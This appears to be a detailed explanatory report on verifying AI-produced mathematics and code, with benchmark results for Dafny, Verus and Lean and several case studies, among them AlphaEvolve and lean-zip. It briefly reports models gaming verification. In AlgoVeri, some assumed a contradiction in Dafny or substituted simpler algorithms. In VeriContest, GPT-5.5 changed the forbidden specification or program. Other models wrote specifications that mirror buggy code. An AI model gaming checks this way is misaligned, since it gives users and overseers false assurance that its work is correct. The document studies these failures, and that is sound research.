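As of August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* listed multiplying 4×4 matrices over the complex numbers with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem. The check accepts only exact numbers, so a submitted solution must write 1/2 instead of 0.5.

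Schemes that satisfy all the coefficient equations can still differ in rounding error, because the equations describe exact arithmetic. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) changed U, V and W again to reduce this error. By one standard measure, the error bound now grows with matrix size as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for their earlier version. In experiments on random matrices, the new variant was almost always more accurate than the other fast methods they tried.

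### From a finite check to a general theorem

A finite check can also support a theorem about problems of every size. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to strengthen results about how hard it is to find even nearly optimal solutions. One result concerns MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. They proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 98.7% of the largest possible number of such links, so a fast method for doing this would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The previous threshold was 98.83%.

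Proofs of this kind translate a problem that is known to be hard into the new problem, one small piece at a time. The pattern for translating a piece is called a gadget. A classic gadget replaces the condition "x1 or x2 or x3 is true" with ten shorter conditions that use an extra variable z:

- x1 is true, x2 is true, x3 is true, and z is true (four conditions)
- no two of x1, x2 and x3 are both true (one condition for each pair)
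- x1 is true or z is false, and the same for x2 and x3 (three conditions)

If at least one of x1, x2 and x3 is true, a suitable choice of z satisfies seven of the gadget's ten constraints. If all three are false, no choice of z satisfies more than six. Anyone can confirm this by trying all 16 combinations of true and false. A general argument, already proved by people, then turns the gap between seven and six into a statement about problems of any size. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem, and only the new gadget has to be checked.

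AlphaEvolve's gadget for MAX-4-CUT has 19 points, with links that occur up to 1,429 times. There are 4^19 ways to put the points into four groups, or about 275 billion. Trying them all for every candidate gadget would have made the search far too slow, so the researchers also had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checker. They scored each new checker by the largest gadgets it could handle in one second on average. The final version was about 10,000 times as fast, largely because it skipped sets of cases that could not affect the result.

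A faster checker may be faster because it is wrong. The researchers compared each version's output with known answers on artificial examples and had a separate language model judge its code. Either safeguard alone let incorrect checkers through, but the researchers inspected the code themselves and found that the two together were sufficient. Brute force was too slow to produce the known answers for large examples, so the researchers took them from earlier checkers that AlphaEvolve had written.

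The researchers checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, as Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan explain in *AI as a research partner* (2025). An error in the fast checker could therefore have made the search miss a good gadget, but it could not have made the theorem false. A search can use an untrusted checker many times for speed and still produce a certain result if a trusted checker verifies the final answer.

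Nagda and colleagues used the same approach to improve a result about the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. They proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest, up from 117/116. For MAX-3-CUT, which uses three groups, their threshold of 96.49% was weaker than the 94.1% that other researchers had already proved by a different method.

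### Models that prove their answers

A model can also learn to produce the certificate. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then proves to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a fast program that a person writes for one task. It may send the model questions over several rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer.

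The verifier must be complete, meaning that some prover can get every correct answer accepted. It must also be sound, meaning that for every input, no prover, however powerful, can get a wrong answer accepted except with a small probability. The model itself has only an average guarantee, called its verifiability, which is the share of inputs from some distribution for which the verifier accepts its answer.

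The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The certificate is the pair 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of the equation, so none can be larger than 18. Such a pair exists for every correct answer, and no pair works for a wrong one.

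Amit and colleagues trained small language models with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. A model trained only to give answers was right 99.8% of the time. One trained on answers with certificates was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised the share of answers proved to 78.3%. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples instead gave the best result, 96.0%.

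The gap between 98.8% and 60.3% consists of correct answers that a cautious user would have to reject. The task is easy for an ordinary program, since Euclid's method finds both the divisor and the certificate every time. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to supply certificates, but not that this is the best way to compute a divisor. Each task also needed its own model and verifier.

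Other researchers use verifiers mainly during training, to make a model's answers easier to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes this from self-proving models, whose verifier checks each answer when somebody uses the model. The difference matters because a model that satisfied a verifier throughout its training can still give a wrong answer later. Some researchers also train the verifier instead of writing it by hand, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). This approach extends to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but a trained verifier may make mistakes.

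### Where answer checking stops

For many tasks, such as finding the shortest delivery route, nobody knows a short certificate that would prove an answer correct. If every shortest route had one, two classes of problems called NP and co-NP would be the same, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Nagda and colleagues also studied this limit in random networks where every point has four links. They asked what share of the links can run between two groups when the points are divided. Their fast method can certify that the share is at most 91.6% in a typical network. If a conjecture by Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu is true, no fast method can certify a limit below 91.1%, even though the true maximum in a typical network is lower. The 91.1% figure comes from a special network that AlphaEvolve found, along with a way to divide it. The scorer could check that division by counting links, without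 having to find the best division.

A verifier can sometimes check an answer by questioning a prover instead of reading a short certificate. *State of the Art Report* (2023) describes Adi Shamir's proof that every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof of this kind. The verifier's questions must be random, because a prover who could predict them could write down the whole conversation in advance as a certificate. The theorem does not limit how long the prover may need to compute its replies, so it does not provide a practical checker for every such problem.

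Checking an answer also doesn't show how long the next one will take, and a program that never finishes gives no answer to check. Checking the coefficient equations doesn't show how fast a scheme will run either. The accurate 48-multiplication variant needs 284 additions and simple scalings, whereas using Strassen's scheme twice takes 49 multiplications and 198 additions. *alphaevolve matrixmul verification*, by the hobbyist phialsbasement, confirmed that AlphaEvolve's scheme works but found that the implementation it tested ran more slowly than Strassen's.

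When a checker rejects an answer, the user can run the program again if its behaviour is random, or switch to a slower program that people trust. If a fast matrix routine fails once in a thousand times, recomputing those products by the schoolbook method adds little to the average running time. But a flight controller that must respond within milliseconds may have no time for a second attempt.

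## What does a proof of correctness establish, and how often can models produce one?

A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, as long as the computer works the way the proof assumes. It does this before the program runs, so users don't need to check each answer or keep a slower program in reserve. Binary search is only a few lines long, but it shows how such a proof works and how that assumption can fail.

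### Proving binary search

Binary search finds a value's place in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The idea is simple, but *Loop invariants* (2012) notes that many programmers get the details wrong the first few times. Suppose the list has n items, a[0] to a[n − 1], and we want the first position whose item is at least some target t:

1. Set lo to 0 and hi to n.
2. While lo < hi, let mid be (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. If a[mid] < t, set lo to mid + 1. Otherwise, set hi to mid.
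3. Return lo.

For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and the target 6, the pair (lo, hi) starts at (0, 5) and becomes (3, 5), then (3, 4), then (3, 3). The program returns 3, the position of the item 7.

The precondition, which must hold before the program runs, is that the list is in ascending order. The postcondition, which must hold when it finishes, is that every item before the returned position is smaller than t and every item from that position on is at least t. If all items are smaller than t, the program returns n.

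The loop can run any number of times, so the proof cannot follow it pass by pass. Instead, it uses an invariant, a statement that is true at every pass:

- 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n
- every item before position lo is smaller than t
- every item at position hi or later is at least t

The invariant holds at the start, because no items come before position 0 and none are at position n or later.

Each pass also preserves the invariant. Since lo < hi, mid is at least lo and less than hi. If a[mid] < t, all earlier items are also less than t because the list is sorted, so the program can safely move lo to mid + 1. If a[mid] is at least t, all later items are too, so the program can safely move hi to mid. In both cases, lo is still at most hi.

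The loop stops when lo is no longer less than hi. The invariant rules out lo > hi, so lo equals hi, and the invariant's statements about the items become the postcondition.

So far, the proof shows that any answer the program returns is right, but not that the program ever returns one. Logicians call this partial correctness. Suppose a programmer wrote "set lo to mid" instead of "set lo to mid + 1". Every pass would still preserve the invariant, but with lo = 3, hi = 4 and a[3] < t, the program would set lo to 3 forever. To prove termination, we need a quantity that is never negative and gets smaller at every pass. In the correct program, we can use hi − lo, as *DAReing to reduce the annotation overheads of verified programs* (2017) does for its binary search.

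### Why the same proof can fail on a real machine

The proof relies on mid lying between lo and hi. That is true for mathematical integers, but a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In Java, if lo + hi is larger than that, the sum wraps around to a negative number.

Suppose the list has 1.5 billion items and the target is near the end. The first pass sets lo to 750,000,001, while hi remains 1,500,000,000. Their sum, 2,250,000,001, wraps around to −2,044,967,295. The program computes a midpoint of about minus one billion and tries to read an item that does not exist. Java's library contained this error for about nine years, until Joshua Bloch, who had written the code, described it in 2006.

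The usual fix is to compute the midpoint as lo + (hi − lo)/2. *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014) analyses a version of Java's routine that does this. For mathematical integers, the new formula gives the same number as the old one, but no intermediate result exceeds hi.

The original proof was correct for a machine with unlimited integers, but the program ran on a machine with limited ones. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore needs to know what arithmetic it assumes. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) translates programs from Rust, a language for systems software, and replaces rounded decimal numbers with exact ones. Li and Wang acknowledge that the resulting proofs apply to idealized computations. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also translates Rust programs, but its translation turns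 an overflow into a failure, so the proof has to show that no overflow occurs.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Researchers mostly use two kinds of tools for such proofs. One kind, which includes Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for Rust, automates most of the reasoning. The programmer writes the preconditions, postconditions and invariants next to the code. The tool turns them into logical formulas, such as "if lo < hi, then mid < hi", and passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that tries to automatically prove statements about numbers, arrays and similar objects.

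When the solver cannot prove a formula, the programmer adds hints, such as an intermediate fact. This may take several attempts, because the solver can stop without an answer or run forever, even on a true formula.

Dafny's integers are unbounded by default, so a binary search that computes the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2` is correct there. If someone copies it into a language with 32-bit integers, the sum can overflow. Verus checks Rust code with fixed-width integers and requires a proof that no addition overflows. This is closer to how the real machine behaves, but it makes the proofs longer.

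In Lean, a program is a mathematical function, and loops usually become functions that call themselves. The author writes the proof as a series of commands called tactics, which can split a claim into cases or apply an earlier theorem. Some tactics can finish routine arithmetic, but the author has to supply much more of the argument than in Dafny. In return, Lean produces a complete proof that anyone can recheck with its small kernel. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, point out that Dafny's result depends on a large solver, and that the widely used solver Z3 has a history of bugs. Lean's kernel can have bugs too, but it has much less code to inspect.

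Lean can also be used to verify programs written in other languages. A tool called Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean functions, relying on Rust's rules about which parts of a program may change a value. A proof about the Lean functions applies to the Rust program only if the translation is correct. Serbanuta and colleagues ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust original's.

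### Matching a trusted program

Sometimes the best specification available is an older program. An equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs give the same output for every input, so nobody has to write a postcondition. For example, a checker that models integers as unbounded will prove the two midpoint formulas equal, but one that models 32-bit arithmetic will find a difference at inputs such as lo = 750,000,001 and hi = 1,500,000,000. There are far too many pairs of 32-bit numbers to test, but a solver can treat the inputs as unknowns and cover all of them at once.

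This works especially well for code without loops, which needs no invariants. CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper and colleagues presented in 2023, uses it to speed up cryptographic arithmetic. It starts from a routine that already has a formal proof, makes random changes to the processor instructions, and keeps those that run faster on the actual processor. A checker then proves that the final version computes the same function as the original. The checker has itself been formally proved correct, so users do not need to trust the search. CryptOpt does not use a language model, but the same check would work on code that one had rewritten.

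Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaEvolve describes a similar task in hardware. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. After the new circuit passed checks that it still worked correctly, Google included the change in the design of an upcoming AI chip. Chip designers routinely use equivalence checkers for such changes because a fault in a finished chip is very expensive to repair.

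A program proved equivalent to an older one shares any mistakes in the older program. If the programs have loops, the proof also needs an argument that links the two computations. Serbanuta and colleagues had to supply one for a problem whose specification simulates a queue by moving people from the front to the back. They replaced the simulation with a simpler function that only counts people, and proved by induction that the two agree.

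### From a program to a theorem: Kakeya sets

In their work on Kakeya sets, Georgiev and colleagues used the program only as a step towards a theorem about infinitely many primes p. A classical two-dimensional construction, which also contains a line in every direction, shows what such a proof requires.

Let p be an odd prime, and let all coordinates be whole numbers modulo p. For each slope m from 0 to p − 1, take the line y = mx − m². A point (x, y) is on one of these lines if the equation m² − xm + y = 0 has a solution m. By the quadratic formula, this happens exactly when x² − 4y is a square modulo p.

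For any fixed x, the expression x² − 4y takes every value once as y varies, and (p + 1)/2 of those values are squares. The lines therefore cover (p + 1)/2 points in each of the p columns. Adding one vertical line fills the remaining (p − 1)/2 points of one column, bringing the total to p(p + 1)/2 + (p − 1)/2. That is 17 of the 25 points for p = 5, and 31 of the 49 for p = 7.

A program can count the points for p = 5, 7 and many more primes, but only the argument about squares covers every prime. In three dimensions, tests of AlphaEvolve's program likewise covered only some primes. Deep Think's prose proof also covered the untested primes, but it might still have contained a gap, a possibility that AlphaProof's formal version in Lean ruled out.

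The theorem is about the sets, not AlphaEvolve's code. If the code had a bug that appeared only at some large prime, the theorem would still be true. Someone who wanted to rely on the code for large primes would need a separate proof that it builds the sets in the theorem.

### Scores in early 2026

AlgoVeri, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures how much the choice of verification tool matters. It poses 77 textbook algorithms, from sorting to balanced search trees and network flow, in Dafny, Verus and Lean, with the same preconditions and postconditions in each. The model receives the specification, writes both the program and the proof, and can revise them in response to error messages. GPT-5.3 Codex had 8 rounds and the other models had 15. Because different algorithms can meet the same specification, a language model also judged whether each accepted program used the requested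 one.

| Share of AlgoVeri problems solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |

Without the judge, Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 55.8% in Dafny. Some of the rejected programs used a simpler algorithm than the problem asked for. Others avoided proving correctness, for example by telling Dafny to assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

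Gemini 3 Flash's typical errors differed by language. In Dafny, it soon fixed its syntax and then worked on the logic. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds because it had to satisfy both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean, it often cited theorems that do not exist or failed to apply real ones. All the models did best on sorting and basic data structures and worst on problems such as network algorithms, where the proof has to keep track of the whole structure.

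VeriContest tests proving separately from programming. In its proof task, Xie and colleagues gave ten models a specification and a correct Rust program, and asked them to add whatever Verus needed to accept the program. The median program has 33 lines, and the median reference proof has 94.

The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded at the proof task on 13.8% of the 1,006 problems at its first attempt. Its success rate was 30.4% on the easiest group of problems from the contest site Codeforces and 3.7% on the hardest. When it had to write the specification, program and proof together, its overall score was 6.8%. It could write a correct program from an ordinary description for 97.5% of the 1,006 problems.

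Syntax errors were the most common failure in the proof task for every model. Changing the specification or the program, which the rules forbid, accounted for 36% of GPT-5.5's failures.

Error messages more than doubled GPT-5.5's success rate on a sample of 200 problems, from 20.5% with ten independent attempts to 48.5% after ten rounds of repair. These figures would probably be lower for contest problems in general, because Xie and colleagues dropped 354 problems they could not verify within their time limits.

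### Scores in late 2026

Newer models have surpassed these results. In *Maestro*, Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) gave AlgoVeri's 77 Lean problems to ordinary coding agents with four newer models. The agents solved 69 to 71 of them. Maestro, a system in which a coordinator reads reports from several provers and revises the overall plan, solved 75 or 76.

Serbanuta and colleagues then used Claude Opus 5.5 on VeriContest's programs. They translated the 1,007 problems in the benchmark at the time into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. The model proved all of them in about 35 hours. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and 71% of the proofs passed the first official check.

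This setting was much easier than a single attempt in Verus because the agents could submit each proof up to 40 times, run Lean as often as they liked between submissions, and look at other accepted proofs. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which makes the translation and proof tool.

They therefore also tried the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some in training. That objection is weaker for the Lean results, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

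Models still fail many of the problems in other tests. Li and Wang's AutoSpec contains 159 Rust programs with specifications in Lean. Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of them correct, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol proved 18.9%. On the 66 longer programs, Opus 5.5 proved only 50.0%. In *ProofCoder* (2026), GPT-6 Sol proved 120 of 200 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from a software verification competition when it wrote each proof as a whole.

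GPT-6 Sol's low score on AutoSpec is surprising, because it proved at least nine out of ten theorems at every setting in a small sample from VeriContest. Both projects translate Rust into Lean with versions of Aeneas, so the language does not explain the difference. AutoSpec has more demanding specifications and allowed only 100 tool calls per problem, including calls to read files and run Lean.

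A benchmark score depends on the instructions a model receives, as well as on the model and the budget. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash originally solved 17 of AutoSpec's problems. Li and Wang then gave it a guide with useful lemmas and templates for proofs about loops, but no solutions, and it solved another 34.

Dafny results had also improved by the middle of the year. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, where the model has to fill in missing invariants and hints.

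### Why invariants are hard to find

A loop invariant must be strong enough to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. It must also be weak enough to hold at the start and remain true after every pass, as *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (2009) explains. The postcondition itself usually can't serve as the invariant, because it becomes true only at the end.

The specification doesn't contain the invariant either, since the invariant depends on how the program works. A program that checks the items one by one can have the same postcondition as binary search but needs a different invariant. No method can find a suitable invariant for every loop, because the problem is undecidable, as *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out.

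Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, show how a model can come close to a proof and still fail. In their example, a variable *a* starts at 0, and a loop adds or subtracts 1 on each of *m* passes. A counter *j* starts at 1 and rises by 1 on each pass, and the loop stops when *j* > *m*. The task is to prove that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*.

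OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed that a is always between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j is at least 1. Both statements are true and capture the important idea. But when the loop ends, the proof establishes only that j is greater than m. The invariant allows j to be m + 100, in which case a could be far outside the required range. GPT-4o also needed to state that j is at most m + 1.

When the researchers told the model only that its invariant was insufficient, it proposed that a is always between −m and m. This is also true, but it is not enough on its own for a proof, because it does not rule out a pass that starts with a equal to m and raises it to m + 1.

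The researchers then had the model explain its reasoning and checked the individual steps with a solver. The solver rejected the step from "j > m" to "j = m + 1", and the model used that result to add the missing bound. With GPT-4.1, this method found suitable invariants for 445 of 460 small C programs.

A model can write the right invariant and still fail to prove that the loop preserves it. In VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a binary search with the same invariant as above, but Verus rejected the proof because it could not verify that all items before mid + 1 are smaller than the target. This follows from the list being sorted, but the model had not stated the connection in a form that the solver could use.

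Many of the steps in successful proofs also concern loops. In Opus 5.5's proofs for AutoSpec, the largest 10% of theorems contained 48.5% of the proof steps, and most of these large theorems concerned loops, recursion or invariants. Splitting a claim into cases or parts made up 27.6% of the steps in these proofs, but only 11.8% in the mathematical proof that Li and Wang compared them with, a formal proof of a recent result about the equations of fluid flow. A program's branches and loops create many cases, even when the mathematics in each is simple.

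### Writing the program and the proof together

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in the 1970s that programmers should develop a program and its proof together. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Its system first sketches both the program and the proof, including any invariants, then writes them out in Lean.

They illustrate the benefit with a program that finds the largest number in a list. One version returns the larger of the first item and the maximum of the rest. Its proof can follow the same steps, because if the postcondition holds for the rest of the list, it is easy to show that it holds for the whole list. Another version goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far. This version is shorter and more common, but its proof needs an extra statement that covers every possible starting value of the tracked number.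 If a model writes the program first, the need for this statement may become clear only after a proof attempt fails.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks. Planning the program and the proof together solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more problems than the better of two ordinary approaches. With Claude Opus 4.7, it also solved 3.3 to 8.3 points more than planning only the program. They ran each combination only once, and some of the gains amount to only a few problems, such as a 5.2-point gain on AlgoVeri, which is four problems. The benefit may also be smaller for newer models, since the coding agents in the Maestro experiments solved about nine in ten AlgoVeri problems without this kind of planning.

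A model that writes its own program may write one that is easy to prove correct but slow. For example, checking every item in a sorted list can meet the same postcondition as binary search and is much easier to prove correct. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore added to each problem instructions about the algorithm or its speed, and counted a solution only if it followed them.

Working on the program and its proof together can also expose faults in the program. One AlgoVeri problem concerns network flow, and its specification differs from the textbooks in how it treats a link that is listed twice. In the Maestro experiments, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the standard algorithm, which passed all the tests. When parts of the proof failed, Maestro found a network on which the program broke the specification. Opus 5 then repaired the program and proved it correct.

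A search loop such as AlphaEvolve selects programs by their scores, regardless of how easy they are to prove correct. Results on VeriContest suggest that current models can still often prove a finished program correct, at least if it is only a few dozen lines long. For a program that is harder to prove, a model could write a simpler version with its proof, then prove that the two programs are equivalent. CryptOpt already does something similar for code without loops.

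## Does the proved statement say what was wanted?

All the proofs in the previous section start from a specification that the verifier takes as given. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, separates two properties that a user needs. Conformance means the program satisfies a formal reading of the request, which software can often decide. Fidelity means the reading matches what the user had in mind, which no procedure can decide.

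A checker can only compare things that somebody has written down precisely. To check a specification against an intention, a person would have to write the intention as a second precise statement, which might also fail to match what they wanted. Supplying a proof gets around Rice's theorem, but nothing similar gets around this problem. A single output that the specification allows but the person rejects on seeing it is still enough to show that the specification is wrong. *Intent Formalization* (2026) names the problem of translating informal wishes into checkable statements, and counts ordinary tests among those statements.

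### Five attempts to specify sorting

A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only ascending order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use this example in *claimcheck* to show how a verified program can be worthless. The obvious repairs to the specification are also incomplete. For the input 2, 1, 2, the right output is 1, 2, 2, but each incomplete specification in the table below also allows a wrong one. Each row keeps the requirements of the rows above it.

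| Requirement added | Wrong output still allowed |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | the empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every output item occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every input item occurs in the output | 1, 1, 2 |
| Each value occurs equally often in both | none |

For the last version, we can prove that every input has exactly one allowed output. The smallest value must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. The proof rules out every other output, which no list of examples could do. The specification may still be wrong, for instance if the user wanted the largest items first. The method works only for tasks with a single right answer, so it would not suit a delivery problem where two routes can be equally short.

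### Vacuous statements

Mistakes in a precondition can be worse. A statement of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q" is false only if some input satisfies P and its output fails Q. If no input satisfies P, the statement is vacuous, meaning it is true whatever the program does.

Suppose the precondition for a search program requires a list in which each item is smaller than the next and the target occurs twice. No list meets both conditions. A program that always returns 0 therefore has a valid proof for any postcondition, and a proof assistant will accept the proof.

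One example that meets the conditions is enough to show that they can be met. If the precondition requires only that the list be in ascending order, the list 2, 3, 5 meets it, and a proof assistant can confirm that. For each rule about a hardware design, Shashank's system automatically looks for a situation in which the rule applies, and flags the rule if it can prove that there is none.

One example shows only that the proved statement applies to at least one input. If the precondition allows only lists of one item, a sorting program can satisfy the statement without doing anything useful. An ordinary or awkward example, such as a long list with repeated items, is therefore a better check than the simplest one.

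### Lean statements and the papers beside them

Xena illustrates the gap with a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that a^n + b^n is never equal to c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though no proof of it could pass.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake right away, but trying to prove a theorem doesn't reveal a mistake that makes it easier to prove. For example, if the author had excluded zero but required n to be a multiple of 4, the statement would be one that Fermat himself proved centuries ago.

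Of the 290 OpenAI manuscripts with Lean code, roughly 38, or about one in eight, have code that does not state the main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Xena's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished when the collection went online.

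Someone who knows Lean can usually spot such a mismatch by comparing two statements, without reading the proof. This is much harder when the statement depends on new definitions. Human experts have checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but Mathlib does not cover everything. In one Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, just stating the conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

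The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The proof file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines are definitions that determine what the theorem says. They include definitions of all the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no general family. Mathlib still lacks most of these. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

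That evidence exposes some errors better than others. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and could not be proved. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

### The lean-zip case

In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, with little human guidance. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, describes the work. Claude first wrote a readable version in Lean, which passed the original library's tests, and then stated and proved properties of that version. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one, was still in progress.

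The main theorem of the new library, lean-zip, is that compressing data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about one gigabyte) at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original data. De Moura explains that the size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof, with a fixed budget of steps, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. A slide from de Moura's March talk, *Lean* (2026), described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." without mentioning the limit.

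The theorem is useful, but a pair of programs that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed. Decompressors often receive files from strangers, and the theorem does not cover how lean-zip handles such files when they are damaged or malicious.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code would not know it was verified. The agent then fuzzed the library, running it on many automatically altered inputs to look for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers made more than 105 million runs in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

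It found two faults. The first was in the lean-zip code that opens ZIP archives. The code read the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. The standard unzip program checks the listed size first. No theorem covered the archive code, so no proof had failed.

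The second fault was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, using 64-bit arithmetic. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more than 23 bytes into the space, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take control of a computer. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 released by then, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. It resembles the overflow in binary search, but a careful proof about lean-zip would not have exposed it, because the theorem treats data as a sequence of bytes and does not cover memory.

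The agent found no memory faults in the Lean application code, which is a good result for a library of this kind. According to the post, researchers who tested CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, had a similar result in 2011. They found errors in its unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages. The theorem about lean-zip is still true, but someone who installed the library because it was "verified" would have been exposed to both faults.

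### When models write the specification too

People supplied the specifications for most of the benchmarks in the previous section. A user who has only a request in ordinary language needs the model to write the specification too. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how well that works on 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model received a short description and the function's name and input types. It wrote a specification, which it could not change afterwards, and then a program. The language's verifier checked the program against the specification.

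The researchers had prepared a hidden list of conditions that each specification should contain. A solver tested whether the model's postconditions implied the listed ones. For preconditions, it tested whether the listed ones implied the model's, so that a model got no credit for excluding inputs that the program should handle.

Across four models, 71% of the programs passed the verifier on the first attempt, but only about 44% also had a specification that covered the whole list. The best model was Claude Sonnet 5:

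| Claude Sonnet 5, out of 100 problems | Program verified | Requirement also fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 |
| Java | 90 | 65 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 |
| Python | 79 | 76 |

One Python problem asked for a function that returns x if a flag is true and y otherwise. The specification described only the first case, so a program that always returned x would have passed. Some other omissions are more debatable, because a short request can leave open details that the hidden list settles. The scoring also gives no credit for conditions it cannot parse.

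Repairing the programs helped much less than the verifier's results suggested. When DeepSeek V3.2 could revise its C programs, the number that passed verification rose from 34 to 60, but the number that also covered the requirement rose only from 8 to 11. Asking models to list the requirements before writing the specification improved coverage, though fuller specifications were often harder to prove. For Kimi K2.7 Code's Rust programs, the share of conditions covered rose from 70% to 76%, while the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. Combining this step with repair brought the average success rate to 49%.

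A verifier's acceptance rate can mean almost nothing if nobody checks the specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its 1,640 attempts at simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, because the worked example in the system's instructions had none. Dafny still proved that these programs terminate, but not that they give the right answers. In the researchers' own system, which requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification, 11% to 15% of the verified Rust programs failed hidden tests. Faulty specifications are the likely cause, though errors in the tests or the translation would cause the same failures.

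A model that can see the program may copy its mistakes into the specification. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list but actually returns the last one. A model that describes the code will write "the result equals the last item", and the verifier will accept it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,403 C programs written by human contestants, of which 903 were wrong. The models received the problem description and the code, but were not told whether the code was correct. A wrong program should fail against a faithful specification, but some passed because their specifications were too weak to expose the error or followed the faulty code. More elaborate prompts did not eliminate the problem. An earlier method, in which a model reasons about the program in ordinary language, was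 better at predicting whether a program met its description.

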